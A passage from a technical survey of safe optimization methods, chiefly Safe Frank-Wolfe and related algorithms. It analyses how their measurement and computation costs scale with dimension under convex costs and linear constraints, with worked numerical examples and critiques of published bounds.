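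The safety guarantee carries over to the original problem only if the compression preserves distances between controllers, keeping similar ones close and different ones apart. A linear method such as principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, can be enough if the number of directions it keeps exceeds the effective dimension. Wei and colleagues warn that an imperfect compression could lead to unsafe behaviour.

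The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's. Each measurement must be safe with probability at least α, which the user chooses. The learner accepts a decision if μ + bσ ≥ 0, where b depends on α. For α = 0.95, b is −1.64, which gives a pessimistic test like SafeOpt's. For α = 0.2, b can be as high as 0.84, so the learner may try decisions that are probably unsafe. Even α = 0.95 is a loose standard over a long run, because 100 independent measurements that each have a 95% chance of being safe have less than a 1% chance of all being safe.

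Wei and colleagues ran a synthetic test with 1,000 parameters but only 40 directions that mattered, and compressed the problem to 50 dimensions. SafeOpt failed to expand its safe set. HdSafeBO found a better decision than the other five methods, with an objective value of 3.96 against 3.07 for LineBO, the next best. It also had the highest share of safe samples, at 81% compared with 77% to 78% for the others, but that would still be too low for a drone that breaks when it crashes.

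Another test used a simulated arm in which 55 muscles had to turn a bottle upright. Grouping the muscles into five patterns of activity reduced the controller's parameters from 3,575 to 325. None of the competing methods made progress with all 3,575 parameters. Even with 325, they learned more slowly than HdSafeBO and tried more unsafe controllers.

Wei and colleagues also used the method to choose spinal stimulation settings for a paraplegic patient. They started from 132 configurations based on clinical knowledge and ran 504 more trials over a month. Control improved for seven of the eight target muscles. Three configurations were unsafe, causing large leg movements but no pain or injury. This is good evidence that the method can be useful in a clinic, but not that it works with thousands of parameters, because each configuration is described by 17 numbers. Clinical knowledge had also restricted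 which settings were searched.

The table compares the methods by the largest problem on which researchers tested them with a safety constraint.

| Method | Most parameters | Basis for safety | Guarantee of finding a good decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 10 | GP intervals, heuristic | none |
| SafeOpt with a local solver | 4 | GP intervals | none if the solver misses expanders |
| Information-theoretic exploration | 5, or 10 using lines | GP intervals | uncertainty shrinks if the safe set stops growing |
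| LoS-GP-UCB | 10 | Lipschitz constant and noise limit | none |
| SafeLineBO | 10 in benchmarks | GP intervals on each line | rates proved only without constraints |
| HdSafeBO | 3,575, reduced to 325 | chosen probability per measurement | none |

All of these methods reduce the computation needed to choose the next measurement. None has been proved to need only a polynomial number of measurements for smooth functions in general, and the lower bounds make such a proof unlikely. Only LineBO has a polynomial rate, which is local and requires strong convexity. Methods that enforce strict safety have also been applied mostly to small problems. Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 extension of SafeOpt, for example, tuned two parameters.

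Structures other than convexity can also help. Researchers working on high-dimensional Bayesian optimization without safety constraints often assume that the function is additive, meaning a sum of parts that each depend on only a few parameters. If each part depends on a single parameter and has a squared exponential kernel, the information gain grows roughly as d·(log T)² instead of (log T)^(d+1). For ten parameters and a thousand measurements, this is about 480 instead of 1.7 billion, ignoring constants.

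If SafeOpt assumes that the effect of changing one parameter never depends on the values of the others, and the function's norm stays bounded as d grows, the bound on its measurements over the whole run grows only as d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner would still have to search a d-dimensional space for each decision. The assumption is also strong, though linear functions satisfy it, with only one unknown slope per parameter.

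## How Safe Frank-Wolfe uses a convex cost and linear constraints

Safe Frank-Wolfe (Usmanova et al., 2019) measures the constraints near the current decision, solves a linear problem to find a direction, and moves part of the way toward the solution. It needs no grid and doesn't search the decision space for its next experiment. These local steps can find the best decision overall because the gradient of a convex cost at one point gives a lower bound on the cost everywhere, and a few local measurements of a linear constraint determine the whole constraint.

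### One gradient bounds the cost everywhere

The graph of a convex function never falls below any of its tangents:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·(y − x) for every y

This follows from the definition of convexity, which gives f(x + t(y − x)) ≤ (1 − t)·f(x) + t·f(y) for the point a fraction t of the way from x to y. Rearranging gives f(y) ≥ f(x) + [f(x + t(y − x)) − f(x)]/t. As t shrinks to zero, the last term becomes the slope of f at x in the direction of y.

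The inequality rules out the hidden dips that make smooth functions take many measurements to optimize. Suppose a learner measures a gradient of zero at a point x. If it knows only that the function is smooth, any of the 10^d cells it has not visited may still contain a dip. But if the function is convex, the inequality becomes f(y) ≥ f(x) for every y, so the learner has found the minimum with one measurement.

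A gradient that isn't zero is also informative. Usmanova and colleagues tested their method on a quadratic cost, which in two dimensions is

f(x) = ½(x₁ − 2)² + ½(x₂ − 0.5)²

Both coordinates must lie between −1 and 1, but the learner doesn't know these limits. At (0, 0) the cost is 2.125 and the gradient is (−2, −0.5). Because the cost is convex, its value at any y is at least 2.125 − 2y₁ − 0.5y₂. Within the feasible square, this lower bound is smallest at the corner (1, 1), where it equals −0.375, so no feasible decision can improve on (0, 0) by more than 2.5. The best feasible decision, (1, 0.5), improves on it by 1.625.

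The same calculation works for any convex cost and any feasible set D. It gives an upper limit on how far the current decision is from the best one:

f(x) − f(x*) ≤ g(x), where g(x) = the maximum over s in D of ∇f(x)·(x − s)

*Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints* (Fereydounian, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2020) defines g(x) as the Frank-Wolfe gap. A learner can stop when the gap falls below the desired accuracy ε. The 2019 paper prints a different formula, the minimum of ∇f(x)·s, which omits the ∇f(x)·x term. At (0, 0) that formula gives −2.5, which cannot be an upper bound on a positive error, so the paper's stopping test works only with the full gap.

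### Local measurements determine a linear constraint everywhere

A measurement at x returns a·x − b plus noise for each of the m linear constraints a·x ≤ b. Without noise, d + 1 measurements at suitable points would determine every constraint.

Noise makes the answer less certain far from the measurements. Suppose the learner divides N measurements evenly among 2d points, one step of length ω₀ forwards and one backwards along each axis from a central point. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the learner fits the constraint by least squares, the prediction at a distance r from the centre has a standard error of

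(σ/√N) · √(1 + d·r²/ω₀²)

With σ = 0.01, ω₀ = 0.01 and 100 measurements, the standard error one unit from the centre is 0.14 in two dimensions and 0.32 in ten. The error is larger there than at the centre because the learner is extrapolating to a hundred times the distance at which it measured. But the error grows only in proportion to the distance and to the square root of d, and more measurements reduce it.

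Under a linear constraint, repeating any set of measurements around one point improves the estimate of the whole boundary. By contrast, under a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel and a length-scale of 0.1, the values at two points one unit apart have a correlation of about 10^−22. Even unlimited measurements at one point would give practically no information about the other, so SafeOpt has to take measurements at both.

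### The steps of one iteration

The original Frank-Wolfe method, from 1956, minimizes a convex function over a known feasible set. Safe Frank-Wolfe replaces the known set with an estimate and refines it along the way. The learner starts from a feasible decision x₀. In iteration t, it does the following:

1. It measures the constraints at the 2d points x_t ± ω₀e_i, where e_i is a step of length one along axis i. It repeats the measurement several times at each point.
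2. It fits all the constraints by least squares, using every measurement since the start. The fitted constraints, â·x ≤ b̂, define an estimated feasible set D̂_t.
3. It obtains the gradient of the cost at x_t.
4. It finds the decision ŝ_t in D̂_t that minimizes ∇f(x_t)·s. This is a linear program, a standard problem that computers can solve in polynomial time.
5. It moves to x_{t+1} = x_t + (ŝ_t − x_t)/(t + 2).

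The target ŝ_t is the decision that would be best if the cost were replaced by its tangent at x_t. Finding it is a linear program, which always has a solution at a corner of the feasible set, so the learner aims at a corner each time. Even when the best decision isn't at a corner, the learner can get close to it by moving towards several corners in turn.

### A first step in two dimensions

This example uses the quadratic cost above, with x₀ = (0, 0), ω₀ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01. The learner measures 25 times at each of four points. The averages below, for the two upper limits x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, are invented but typical for this amount of noise. The learner also fits the two lower limits, which don't affect this step.

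| Point | Average for x₁ ≤ 1 | Average for x₂ ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | −0.901 | −1.001 |
| (−0.1, 0) | −1.097 | −1.003 |
| (0, 0.1) | −1.001 | −0.901 |
| (0, −0.1) | −0.997 | −1.103 |

With points arranged like this, least squares is simple. Each slope is the difference between two opposite averages divided by 2ω₀, and b̂ is the mean of the four averages with its sign reversed. For the first constraint, the slopes are (−0.901 + 1.097)/0.2 = 0.98 and (−1.001 + 0.997)/0.2 = −0.02, and b̂ is 0.999. The fitted constraints are

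0.98x₁ − 0.02x₂ ≤ 0.999

0.01x₁ + 1.01x₂ ≤ 1.002

The gradient is (−2, −0.5), so increasing either coordinate lowers the linear program's objective, and increasing the first lowers it more. The solution is the corner where the two fitted lines cross, (1.039, 0.982), which is slightly unsafe because its first coordinate is above 1. But the step size in the first iteration is 1/2, so the learner moves only halfway there, to (0.520, 0.491). This point is well inside the true square, and its cost is about 1.10, down from 2.125.

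In the next iteration, the target is again close to (1, 1) and the step size is 1/3, so the learner moves to about (0.68, 0.66). The second coordinate is now above its ideal value of 0.5, so the target switches to the corner near (1, −1). From then on, the second coordinate moves back and forth around 0.5 in shrinking steps, while the first keeps moving towards 1.

### Confidence in the constraints

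The learner has to be sure that each new decision is safe, even though the fitted constraints are slightly wrong. For each constraint, Usmanova and colleagues therefore consider all the values of z = (a, b) that fit the data reasonably well. These form an ellipsoid around the estimate β̂ = (â, b̂):

(β̂ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (β̂ − z) ≤ φ²

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimate, so the ellipsoid is longest in the directions where the estimate is most uncertain. The multiplier φ scales the ellipsoid so that it contains the true values with high probability.

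A decision is in the safe set if it satisfies the constraint for every (a, b) in the ellipsoid, and likewise for the other constraints. The learner doesn't need to check these infinitely many possibilities separately, because the worst one has a simple formula:

â·x − b̂ + φ·(standard error of the prediction at x) ≤ 0

Like SafeOpt's test, this inequality combines a prediction with an allowance for uncertainty. But m such inequalities describe the entire safe set in any dimension, so the learner doesn't need to keep updating a list of points.

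In the example, the new decision is 0.715 from the centre of the measurements. The standard error there is 0.010, about ten times that at the centre. With φ = 3.43, the value Usmanova and colleagues report for their experiments, the allowance is 0.035. Under the fitted constraints, the decision is about 0.5 inside each upper limit, so it passes easily. The target (1.039, 0.982) would fail because it lies exactly on the fitted boundary, with no room for error.

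The right value of φ depends on how the learner chooses its measurement points. If the noise is Gaussian and the points are fixed in advance, a chi-squared distribution with d + 1 degrees of freedom gives a φ of about 3.5 in two dimensions. Safe Frank-Wolfe chooses its points in response to earlier data, so it needs a more general formula, which includes the term √(128·d·log N·log(N²/δ̄)), where δ̄ is the risk allowed per step. With two parameters, a thousand measurements and δ̄ = 0.0067, φ is about 180. The required number of measurements grows with φ², so the experiments used φ = 3.43, a much weaker safety margin than the theorems use. SafeOpt's users also accept a weaker margin than its theorems use when they set β to 2.

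### Why the measurements grow as t²

Usmanova and colleagues prove that in the basic version of Safe Frank-Wolfe, the next decision always falls inside the safe set if the learner takes enough measurements. They set the number of measurements in advance, so this version never computes the safe set.

The number depends on how quickly the learner can approach a boundary. Suppose x₀ satisfies every constraint by a margin of at least ε₀, and the targets lie exactly on the true boundary. Moving a fraction 1/(t + 2) of the way to a boundary leaves a fraction (t + 1)/(t + 2) of the margin. After the steps 0 to t, the remaining margin is at least

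ε₀ · (1/2)·(2/3)·…·((t + 1)/(t + 2)) = ε₀/(t + 2)

The allowance for uncertainty must be smaller than this. It shrinks as 1/√N, so N has to grow as t². The margin after 100 steps may be about an eighth of the margin after 11, which would require roughly 60 times as many measurements in total. Because the fitted boundaries also move a little in each iteration, the proof needs a further factor of (ln t)². The total is

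N_t = C_n · t² · (ln t)²

where C_n is a constant that depends on the problem, including its dimension.

The usual Frank-Wolfe step size is 2/(t + 2), twice as large as the step in Safe Frank-Wolfe. Usmanova and colleagues point out that with the usual step the margin could shrink as 1/t², so the learner would have to reduce its uncertainty faster. By the same reasoning, N would have to grow as t⁴. Their smaller step adds a logarithmic factor to the number of iterations but requires fewer constraint measurements.

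### The guarantees

Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with enough measurements in each iteration, all the decisions x₀, …, x_T are feasible with probability at least 1 − δ. With at least the same probability, the final cost satisfies

f(x_T) − f(x*) ≤ [f(x₀) − f(x*) + ½·C_f·ln(T + 2) + ½·C′·ln ln(T + 2)] / (T + 2)

C_f measures how far the cost can curve above its tangents within the feasible set, and C′ accounts for errors in the fitted constraints. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the learner reaches accuracy ε after about 1/ε iterations.

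The dimension d does not appear explicitly in this bound, and the proof shows why. Let h be the current error, f(x_t) − f(x*). If the learner moved all the way to the target and the cost followed its tangent, the cost would fall by the Frank-Wolfe gap, which is at least h. Moving a fraction γ of the way therefore removes at least γ·h, but curvature gives back up to γ²·C_f/2:

new error ≤ (1 − γ)·h + γ²·C_f/2

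With γ = 1/(t + 2), applying this inequality repeatedly gives an error of about (ln t)/t. The learner never has to try different directions, because the gradient and the linear program give it a good enough one in any number of dimensions.

Unlike SafeOpt's guarantee, Safe Frank-Wolfe's guarantee covers x*, the best feasible decision, because linear constraints define a convex set and the algorithm can reach every part of it.

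The number of constraint measurements does depend on d. The abstract result, Corollary 1 in the 2019 paper, says it grows as d²/ε², but the introduction and the last line of the proof give d³/ε². The larger rate is correct for the paper's confidence ellipsoid, because φ² grows in proportion to d. Fereydounian and colleagues also list the method's rate as d³/ε².

The same confusion affects the operation count. Updating the least-squares fit after one measurement takes about d² operations. Usmanova and colleagues multiply this by d²t² measurements to get d⁴t², ignoring logarithmic factors, plus one linear program per iteration. With d³t² measurements, the result is d⁵t². A program could improve on both counts by averaging the repeated measurements at each point before updating the fit, which would then need only 2d updates per iteration.

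Fereydounian and colleagues later reduced the number of measurements with a related method, Reliable Frank-Wolfe. It measures at the same 2d points and fits the constraints in the same way, but its safety proof compares the feasible set with a slightly smaller copy, made by moving every side inwards. For a convex cost with exact gradients, the bound falls to d²/ε² measurements. The number of gradients is proportional to 1/ε, without the logarithm, even though the method uses the larger step 2/(t + 2).

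### Conditions on the measurements

Several of the method's assumptions are stronger than SafeOpt's. The main version needs exact gradients of the cost, but Usmanova and colleagues describe how to extend it to noisy gradients by averaging more of them in each iteration, which takes about 1/ε³ gradients in total. If the learner can measure only noisy values of the cost, as in SafeOpt, they give a total of about d²/ε³ measurements. Both totals are polynomial in d, and noise in the gradient doesn't affect safety, which depends only on the constraint measurements.

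The method may also take measurements slightly outside the feasible set. The theorems promise that every x_t is safe, but the learner measures the constraints at points up to ω₀ away from x_t, and near the boundary some of these can be unsafe. This would be unacceptable if stepping over the limit caused a crash. The paper's remedy is to tighten every constraint by at least ω₀ times the length of a, so that the measurement points stay within the original limits. The learner can do this by adding the allowance to each measured value. (The printed formula subtracts it, which would loosen the constraint.)

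In the test problem with ω₀ = 0.01, tightening the constraints lowers the highest permitted value of x₁ to 0.99, which raises the best achievable cost by about 0.01. For a final accuracy of ε, the measurement radius ω₀ must therefore shrink roughly in proportion to ε. Because the bound on the number of measurements contains 1/ω₀², it would rise from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴.

A learner with linear constraints can avoid this by taking all its measurements around x₀, with a radius smaller than the starting margin. These measurements are all safe, and the radius doesn't have to shrink. The published proof covers this case because it bounds the uncertainty as if every measurement were around the same point.

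Finally, to choose C_n, the learner has to know several constants, including the noise level, the starting margin, the size of the feasible set and a number that describes its corners. A user who doesn't know the constraints will rarely know all of these.

### Dimension dependence inside the constants

The rate d³/ε² treats these constants as fixed. On many natural problems they change with the dimension. The central quantity in C_n is

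C_δ̄ = (2·φ·σ·d·(Γ₀ + 1)/ρ_min) · √((Γ₀² + 1)/ω₀² + 1)

where Γ₀ is the greatest distance from the origin to a point of the feasible set, and ρ_min describes its corners. C_n is proportional to the square of C_δ̄.

On the cube where each parameter runs from −1 to 1, the corners are √d from the origin, so Γ₀ = √d. Γ₀ appears in two places in the formula, which together multiply the number of measurements by about d² and raise the bound from d³ to d⁵.

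The number of iterations can also grow with the dimension d. The curvature constant C_f is at most the squared diameter of the feasible set times the limit on how fast the gradient can change. For the quadratic test cost that limit is 1, and the cube's squared diameter is 4d, so the bound on iterations grows as d/ε. Because the number of measurements is proportional to the square of the number of iterations, this adds another factor of d².

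| Source | Factor in the number of measurements |
|---|---|
| The confidence ellipsoid has d + 1 dimensions | d |
| Each axis receives only a share of the measurements | d |
| Errors in d constraints combine at a corner | d |
| The cube's corners are √d from its centre | d² |
| The cost curves more across a wider cube, so the learner takes more steps | d² |
| Total on the cube | d⁷ |

d⁷ grows much faster than the advertised d³, and doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by 128, but it is still polynomial. Going from 20 parameters to 21 raises it by about 41%, whereas a grid with ten values per axis becomes ten times as large.

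The remaining constant, ρ_min, is a more serious threat to the polynomial bound. At each corner, d constraints meet, and their coefficients form a d × d matrix. The smallest singular value of a matrix is the least factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ρ_min is the smallest such value across all corners. It is 1 for the cube, but close to zero when some of the constraints at a corner are nearly redundant. A small error in the coefficients then moves the corner a long way. In two dimensions, a corner with an angle of one degree has ρ_min = 0.012, which multiplies the number of measurements by about 6,600.

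ρ_min can shrink exponentially as the dimension grows, even when some decisions are far from every boundary. One example is the part of the cube where x_d ≥ 0 and each parameter is at most twice the next one, so x₁ ≤ 2x₂, x₂ ≤ 2x₃ and so on. The decision with every parameter at 0.5 is more than 0.2 from every boundary, but d of these constraints meet at the origin, and ρ_min is less than 1/2^(d−1). This multiplies the published bound by more than 4^(d−1), which is 262,144 for ten parameters. A convex cost and linear constraints alone therefore do not make this bound polynomial in d.

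The exponential factor probably comes from the proof, which requires an accurate estimate of every corner, while the method needs only a target close to the feasible set. If the fitted constraints are wrong by at most κ at the target ŝ, then ŝ violates the true constraints by at most κ. The start x₀ satisfies them with a margin of at least ε₀, so moving ŝ back towards x₀ by a fraction κ/(κ + ε₀) of the distance makes it feasible. With κ = 0.01 and ε₀ = 0.2, that is about 5% of the way, however sharp the corners are. The same argument in reverse shows that the estimated set contains a decision close to the best true target. A proof based on this argument could use the starting margin ε₀ in place of ρ_min.

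### Experiments on the cube

Usmanova and colleagues ran Safe Frank-Wolfe in several dimensions on the quadratic cost, half the squared distance to the point (2, 0.5, …, 0.5). This point lies outside the cube, so the best decision is (1, 0.5, …, 0.5), on the cube's boundary. They ran the method 20 times in each dimension, with 15 iterations per run, a noise level of 0.01 and a measurement radius of 0.01. They report that the dimension affected only the number of measurements, not the convergence rate.

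This test makes it easy to get that result. Only one of the 2d constraints is active at the best decision, and the first coordinate approaches it along the same path in every dimension. Without noise, that coordinate is 1/16 from the constraint boundary after 15 steps, which accounts for an error of 0.065 whether d is 2 or 20. The other coordinates zigzag around 0.5 and add much smaller errors. The published curves also show the error divided by its starting value. If the learner starts at the centre, the only point with the stated margin of 1, the starting error rises from 1.6 in two dimensions to 3.9 in 20. A test with many active constraints would better show how the method scales.

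The details of the experiment are inconsistent. The text gives the dimensions as 2, 10 and 20, but the figure caption gives 2, 4 and 10. The text also sets C_n to 24d², and with that value the formula C_n·T²·(ln T)² gives a much larger total number of measurements than Usmanova and colleagues report under the figure.

| Dimension d | Total calculated from C_n = 24d² | Reported total | Reported total, adaptive version |
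|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 158,000 | 8,396 | 519 |
| 4 | 634,000 | 16,792 | 1,135 |
| 10 | 4.0 million | 41,980 | 4,275 |
| 20 | 15.8 million | none | none |

The reported totals are exactly 4,198 per dimension, so they grow in proportion to d, not d². The experiments' stated C_n of 96 is also much smaller than the theorem requires. With the paper's constants, the theorem's formula gives C_n ≈ 13,000 in two dimensions, even if the reported φ of 3.43 is multiplied by the noise level of 0.01. The experiments are evidence that the method can work with far fewer measurements than the theory requires, but they don't test the predicted growth rate.

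The adaptive version doesn't need C_n. In iteration t, it takes 2dt measurements, then keeps measuring until the next decision passes the safety test. This makes it more practical, because the user doesn't have to know the shape of the feasible set, and it reduced the reported totals by 90% or more. Usmanova and colleagues explain that the theory assumes the worst case, in which all measurements are around one point. In practice the learner moves, and measurements taken far apart give much more accurate slope estimates than measurements 0.01 apart.

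Between two and ten dimensions, the adaptive total grew roughly as d^1.3. Much of that total was the fixed quota of up to 480 measurements in two dimensions and 2,400 in ten. The extra measurements needed for safety therefore grew faster than the total, from a few dozen to nearly 2,000. Three values of d are too few to establish a rate, but the growth does not look exponential.

### Learning the constraints first

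The paper's other experiment compares Safe Frank-Wolfe with a simpler strategy called robust optimization, which takes all its measurements in a region known to be safe, computes the safe set once, and then runs 15 Frank-Wolfe iterations inside it. With a noise level of 0.1 and the same total of 5,500 measurements, Safe Frank-Wolfe estimated the constraints better and reached a lower cost. Its advantages are that its measurements spread out as it moves and that it can keep refining its estimate of the boundary near the best decision, while robust optimization can never leave the safe set it computed at the start. Safe Frank-Wolfe also solves only linear programs, whereas optimizing over the curved safe set requires solving a second-order cone program, which is harder.

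The comparison depends heavily on how far apart the simpler method may place its measurements, but the paper doesn't give their radius. The centre of the cube has a margin of 1, so a learner there can safely measure at a distance of 0.5. This distance is 50 times the radius in the main experiment and reduces the number of measurements needed for a given accuracy by a factor of up to 2,500.

In ten dimensions with Gaussian noise of 0.01, the standard-error formula implies that about 430 such measurements, all strictly safe, would determine all 20 constraints to within 0.05 everywhere in the cube, with 90% confidence. The adaptive method used ten times as many, so measuring first may well be the better strategy when the starting margin is large. A learner that starts close to a boundary has to keep its first measurements close together, which makes moving inwards to measure much more valuable.

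## What convexity and linearity each contribute

Usmanova and colleagues attribute their polynomial scaling to the combination of a convex objective and linear constraints. Linear constraints make it easy to stay safe whatever the shape of the objective, while a convex objective lets local steps find the best decision. A grid always adds computation but doesn't necessarily add many measurements.

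### A nonconvex cost with linear constraints

Fereydounian and colleagues designed Reliable Frank-Wolfe mainly for this case. It learns the constraints the same way as Safe Frank-Wolfe but takes longer steps and handles noisy gradients differently.

Instead of averaging many noisy gradients in each iteration, Reliable Frank-Wolfe updates a running estimate g:

g_t = G_t(x_t) + (1 − ρ_t)·(g_{t−1} − G_t(x_{t−1}))

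Here G_t is a gradient measurement with one draw of the noise, and ρ_t sets how quickly old information fades. The learner evaluates the same draw at the new and previous decisions, so most of the noise cancels when those decisions are close. This requires repeating a draw exactly, which is possible in a simulator but not across two drone flights.

Without convexity, the method aims only for a stationary point, a decision from which no small feasible step improves the cost to first order. Its measure of progress is the Frank-Wolfe gap, g(x). A step that covers a fraction η of the distance to the target still lowers the cost by at least η·g(x) − η²·C_f/2. The total decrease over T steps cannot exceed f(x₀) − f(x*), so

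average gap ≤ (f(x₀) − f(x*))/(η·T) + η·C_f/2

With η = 1/√T, both terms shrink as 1/√T, and the average gap reaches ε after about 1/ε² steps. This argument bounds only the average, so the method returns one of its decisions at random.

Fereydounian and colleagues give these rates, leaving out logarithmic factors:

| Cost | Gradients | Gradient measurements | Constraint measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
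| Convex | exact | 1/ε | d²/ε² |
| Convex | noisy | 1/ε² | d²/ε⁴ |
| Nonconvex | exact | 1/ε² | d²/ε² |
| Nonconvex | noisy | 1/ε³ | d²/ε⁴ |

The dependence on d is the same in every row, but some of the step sizes are too large for the safety guarantee to hold as stated. For a convex cost with exact gradients, the step size is 2/(t + 2), which equals 1 in the first iteration, so the learner moves all the way to a corner of its estimated feasible set. With symmetric noise, that corner lies outside the true set about half the time or more.

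For a nonconvex cost with exact gradients, the step size is 1/√(t + 2). If the target stays on the same boundary, only 0.26% of the starting margin remains after ten steps, and about a billionth after 100. The error in the estimated boundary is far larger than this remaining margin. The proof moves every side of the feasible set inwards by τ to recover some margin. But this can move a corner by √d·τ/ρ_min, which is at least τ when the constraints have unit-length coefficients, so the inequality does not guarantee a net gain in margin.

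A learner can still achieve polynomial rates safely by first measuring all the constraints around x₀, as in robust optimization. Certifying a copy of the feasible set that is smaller by a fraction s takes about d²/s² measurements, treating the starting margin and the size of the set as fixed. The learner can then run any suitable optimization method inside the certified set. Shrinking the set changes the gap by at most the product of s, the gradient's length and the set's diameter, so s can be proportional to ε. The learner therefore needs about d²/ε² constraint measurements in all four cases, because certifying decisions doesn't use the cost function or its gradients.

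So linear constraints are enough to keep the safety measurements polynomial, but a stationary point may be a poor decision. Take the cost

f(x) = −(x₁² + 0.5x₁) − … − (x_d² + 0.5x_d)

on the cube where each parameter runs from −1 to 1. A parameter contributes −1.5 to the cost at 1 and −0.5 at −1, and moving it slightly inwards from either end raises the cost. All 2^d corners are therefore stationary points. In ten dimensions there are 1,024 of them, with costs from −15 to −5. A Frank-Wolfe learner moves each parameter towards 1 if it starts above −0.25 and towards −1 otherwise. From a uniformly random start, it reaches the best corner with probability 0.625^10, or about 0.9%.

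A learner that knows the form of this cost can minimize it easily. In general, minimizing a nonconvex quadratic over a cube is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The difficulty is computational, since a quadratic in ten dimensions has only 66 coefficients and takes few measurements to learn. For a general smooth cost, the number of measurements can also grow exponentially with dimension, even if the learner knows every constraint from the start.

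### A convex cost with nonconvex constraints

Now suppose the cost is as simple as possible and only the constraint is nonconvex. The learner chooses two numbers, x and y, and wants to make y small:

minimize y subject to h(x) − y ≤ 0, where h(x) = 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x²

The safe decisions lie on or above the curve h. This curve has a valley at x = −1, where its height is −5, and a deeper one at x = 2, where its height is −32. Between them it rises to 0.

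A learner that starts at (−1, 1) and follows the gradient of the cost moves straight down to (−1, −5), where it stops because every small safe step increases y. The best decision is (2, −32), and no unsafe region separates it from the start. The learner could have moved sideways from (−1, 1) to (2, 1), staying at least one unit above the curve, and then descended. But the sideways move does not improve the cost, so a purely local method would not make it.

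SafeOpt could find the deep valley by measuring expanders, but it would need a fine grid. The curve's slope reaches about 25 between the valleys, so a safety margin of 1 lets SafeOpt certify only about 0.04 units at a time.

The same construction works for any function h. Minimizing y above the graph of h is equivalent to minimizing h, so a nonconvex constraint can be as hard as a nonconvex cost that has one fewer parameter. If h is flat except for a hidden dip, every decision with y = 0 is safe and the learner can measure anywhere. With ten parameters in total, a Lipschitz constant of 2 for h, and ε = 0.1, the dip could still be in any of a billion places.

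Convexity of the cost helps only if the feasible set is also convex. The constraints need not be linear, and methods for convex nonlinear constraints also have polynomial bounds. With linear constraints, the learner can also use measurements near its starting point to certify that distant decisions are safe.

### A linear model on a grid

The remaining test is to keep the grid and change only the functions. With a linear kernel, k(x, x′) = x·x′, a GP models linear functions, and a constant extra coordinate can account for the offset b. If X is the matrix whose rows are the n measured decisions, the kernel matrix is XXᵀ. A standard identity for determinants then gives

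½·log det(I + XXᵀ/s²) = ½·log det(I + XᵀX/s²)

The matrix on the left is n × n, but the one on the right is only d × d, however many measurements the learner takes. If every decision has length at most 1, the determinant is largest when the measurements are spread evenly over d perpendicular directions, so

γ_n ≤ (d/2)·log(1 + n/(d·s²))

When a function is linear, measurements after the first few in each direction mostly average out noise. With s = 0.1, a thousand measurements in ten dimensions reveal at most 46 units of information about the function. Under a squared exponential kernel with a short length-scale, the same number of measurements can reveal about 2,300.

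The whole-run argument shows that SafeOpt takes at most C·β²·γ/ε² measurements. Both β² and γ grow roughly in proportion to d, so this bound grows as d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The table uses s = ε = δ = 0.1, B = 1 and the later formula for β.

| Dimension d | γ after 1,000 measurements | Limit on measurements for the whole run | Grid points with ten values per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 17,000 | 100 |
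| 10 | 46 | 260,000 | 10^10 |
| 20 | 85 | 970,000 | 10^20 |

Going from 10 dimensions to 20 multiplies the limit on measurements by less than 4 but the number of grid points by ten billion, so the computation still grows exponentially with dimension.

SafeOpt's published bound does not reflect this benefit, because a linear kernel does not reduce the bound's reachable-set factor. If half of the ten-dimensional grid is reachable, that factor alone is five billion.

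Amani and colleagues' 2020 work on safe GP bandits provides a similar comparison, because its method stays the same while the kernel changes. The known safe set from which the learner first samples has to be varied enough to reveal the whole constraint. About d suitable decisions are enough for a linear constraint, and 66 are enough for a quadratic one in ten dimensions. For a squared exponential kernel, the analysis requires on the order of (d + log(T/ε))^d decisions, which is about 2 × 10^13 when d = 10, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

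Their learner also chooses from a finite set, but the confidence intervals depend on the set's size only through its logarithm. Under their assumption that the functions are random draws from the GP, a grid of 10^10 points adds about 46 to β². A grid with N points per dimension has N^d points, and the logarithm of N^d is d·log N, so the term added to β² grows only linearly with d.

### The grid and the functions side by side

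The next table combines these tests. "Exponential" refers to the worst case over the class of functions.

| | General smooth functions | Convex cost, linear constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Measurements: exponential. Computation: N^d per round. | Measurements: polynomial. Computation: N^d per round. |
| No grid | Measurements: exponential. Computation: potentially exponential for an exact search, or cheap for a heuristic one without a guarantee. | Measurements: polynomial. Computation: polynomial. |

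The linear kernel covers the top right cell only when the cost is linear. For other convex costs, a learner could run Safe Frank-Wolfe but solve each linear program by checking every point of a sufficiently fine grid. This would take about as many measurements as standard Safe Frank-Wolfe but far more computation.

SafeOpt's computation on a box grows exponentially with dimension because it uses a grid. Usmanova and colleagues need only polynomially many measurements because they assume convexity and linearity. For both computation and measurements to be polynomial, their method must make these assumptions and also avoid the grid.

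### When the learner must also learn a linear cost

In a safe linear bandit, the cost is linear too, but the learner knows it only from noisy values. The usual measure of performance is regret, which adds up how much worse each decision was than the best safe one over T rounds. A regret of d√T means an average shortfall of d/√T per round, which falls to ε after d²/ε² rounds.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a constraint that depends on the same unknown vector μ as the cost μ·x. The learner first takes random decisions from a small region that is safe for every plausible μ, then builds a confidence ellipsoid for μ. Among the decisions that are safe for every vector in the ellipsoid, it chooses the one whose cost would be lowest under the most favourable vector.

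The regret bound grows as √T if the best decision is a known positive distance from the unknown constraint's limit, and as T^(2/3) if it lies on that limit. The second case matters more for safe learning because a linear cost usually puts the best decision on a boundary. The √T bound then applies only if that boundary is a known limit of the decision space.

Later methods achieve √T regret without this condition but depend on the safe starting decision. In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020), Aldo Pacchiano and colleagues let the learner choose a probability distribution over decisions and require only its expected cost to satisfy the constraint. This is weaker than safety at every step, since an individual decision may break the limit. The regret bound contains the inverse of the gap between the starting decision's cost and the limit, so a learner that starts close to the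 limit may take much longer to find a better decision.

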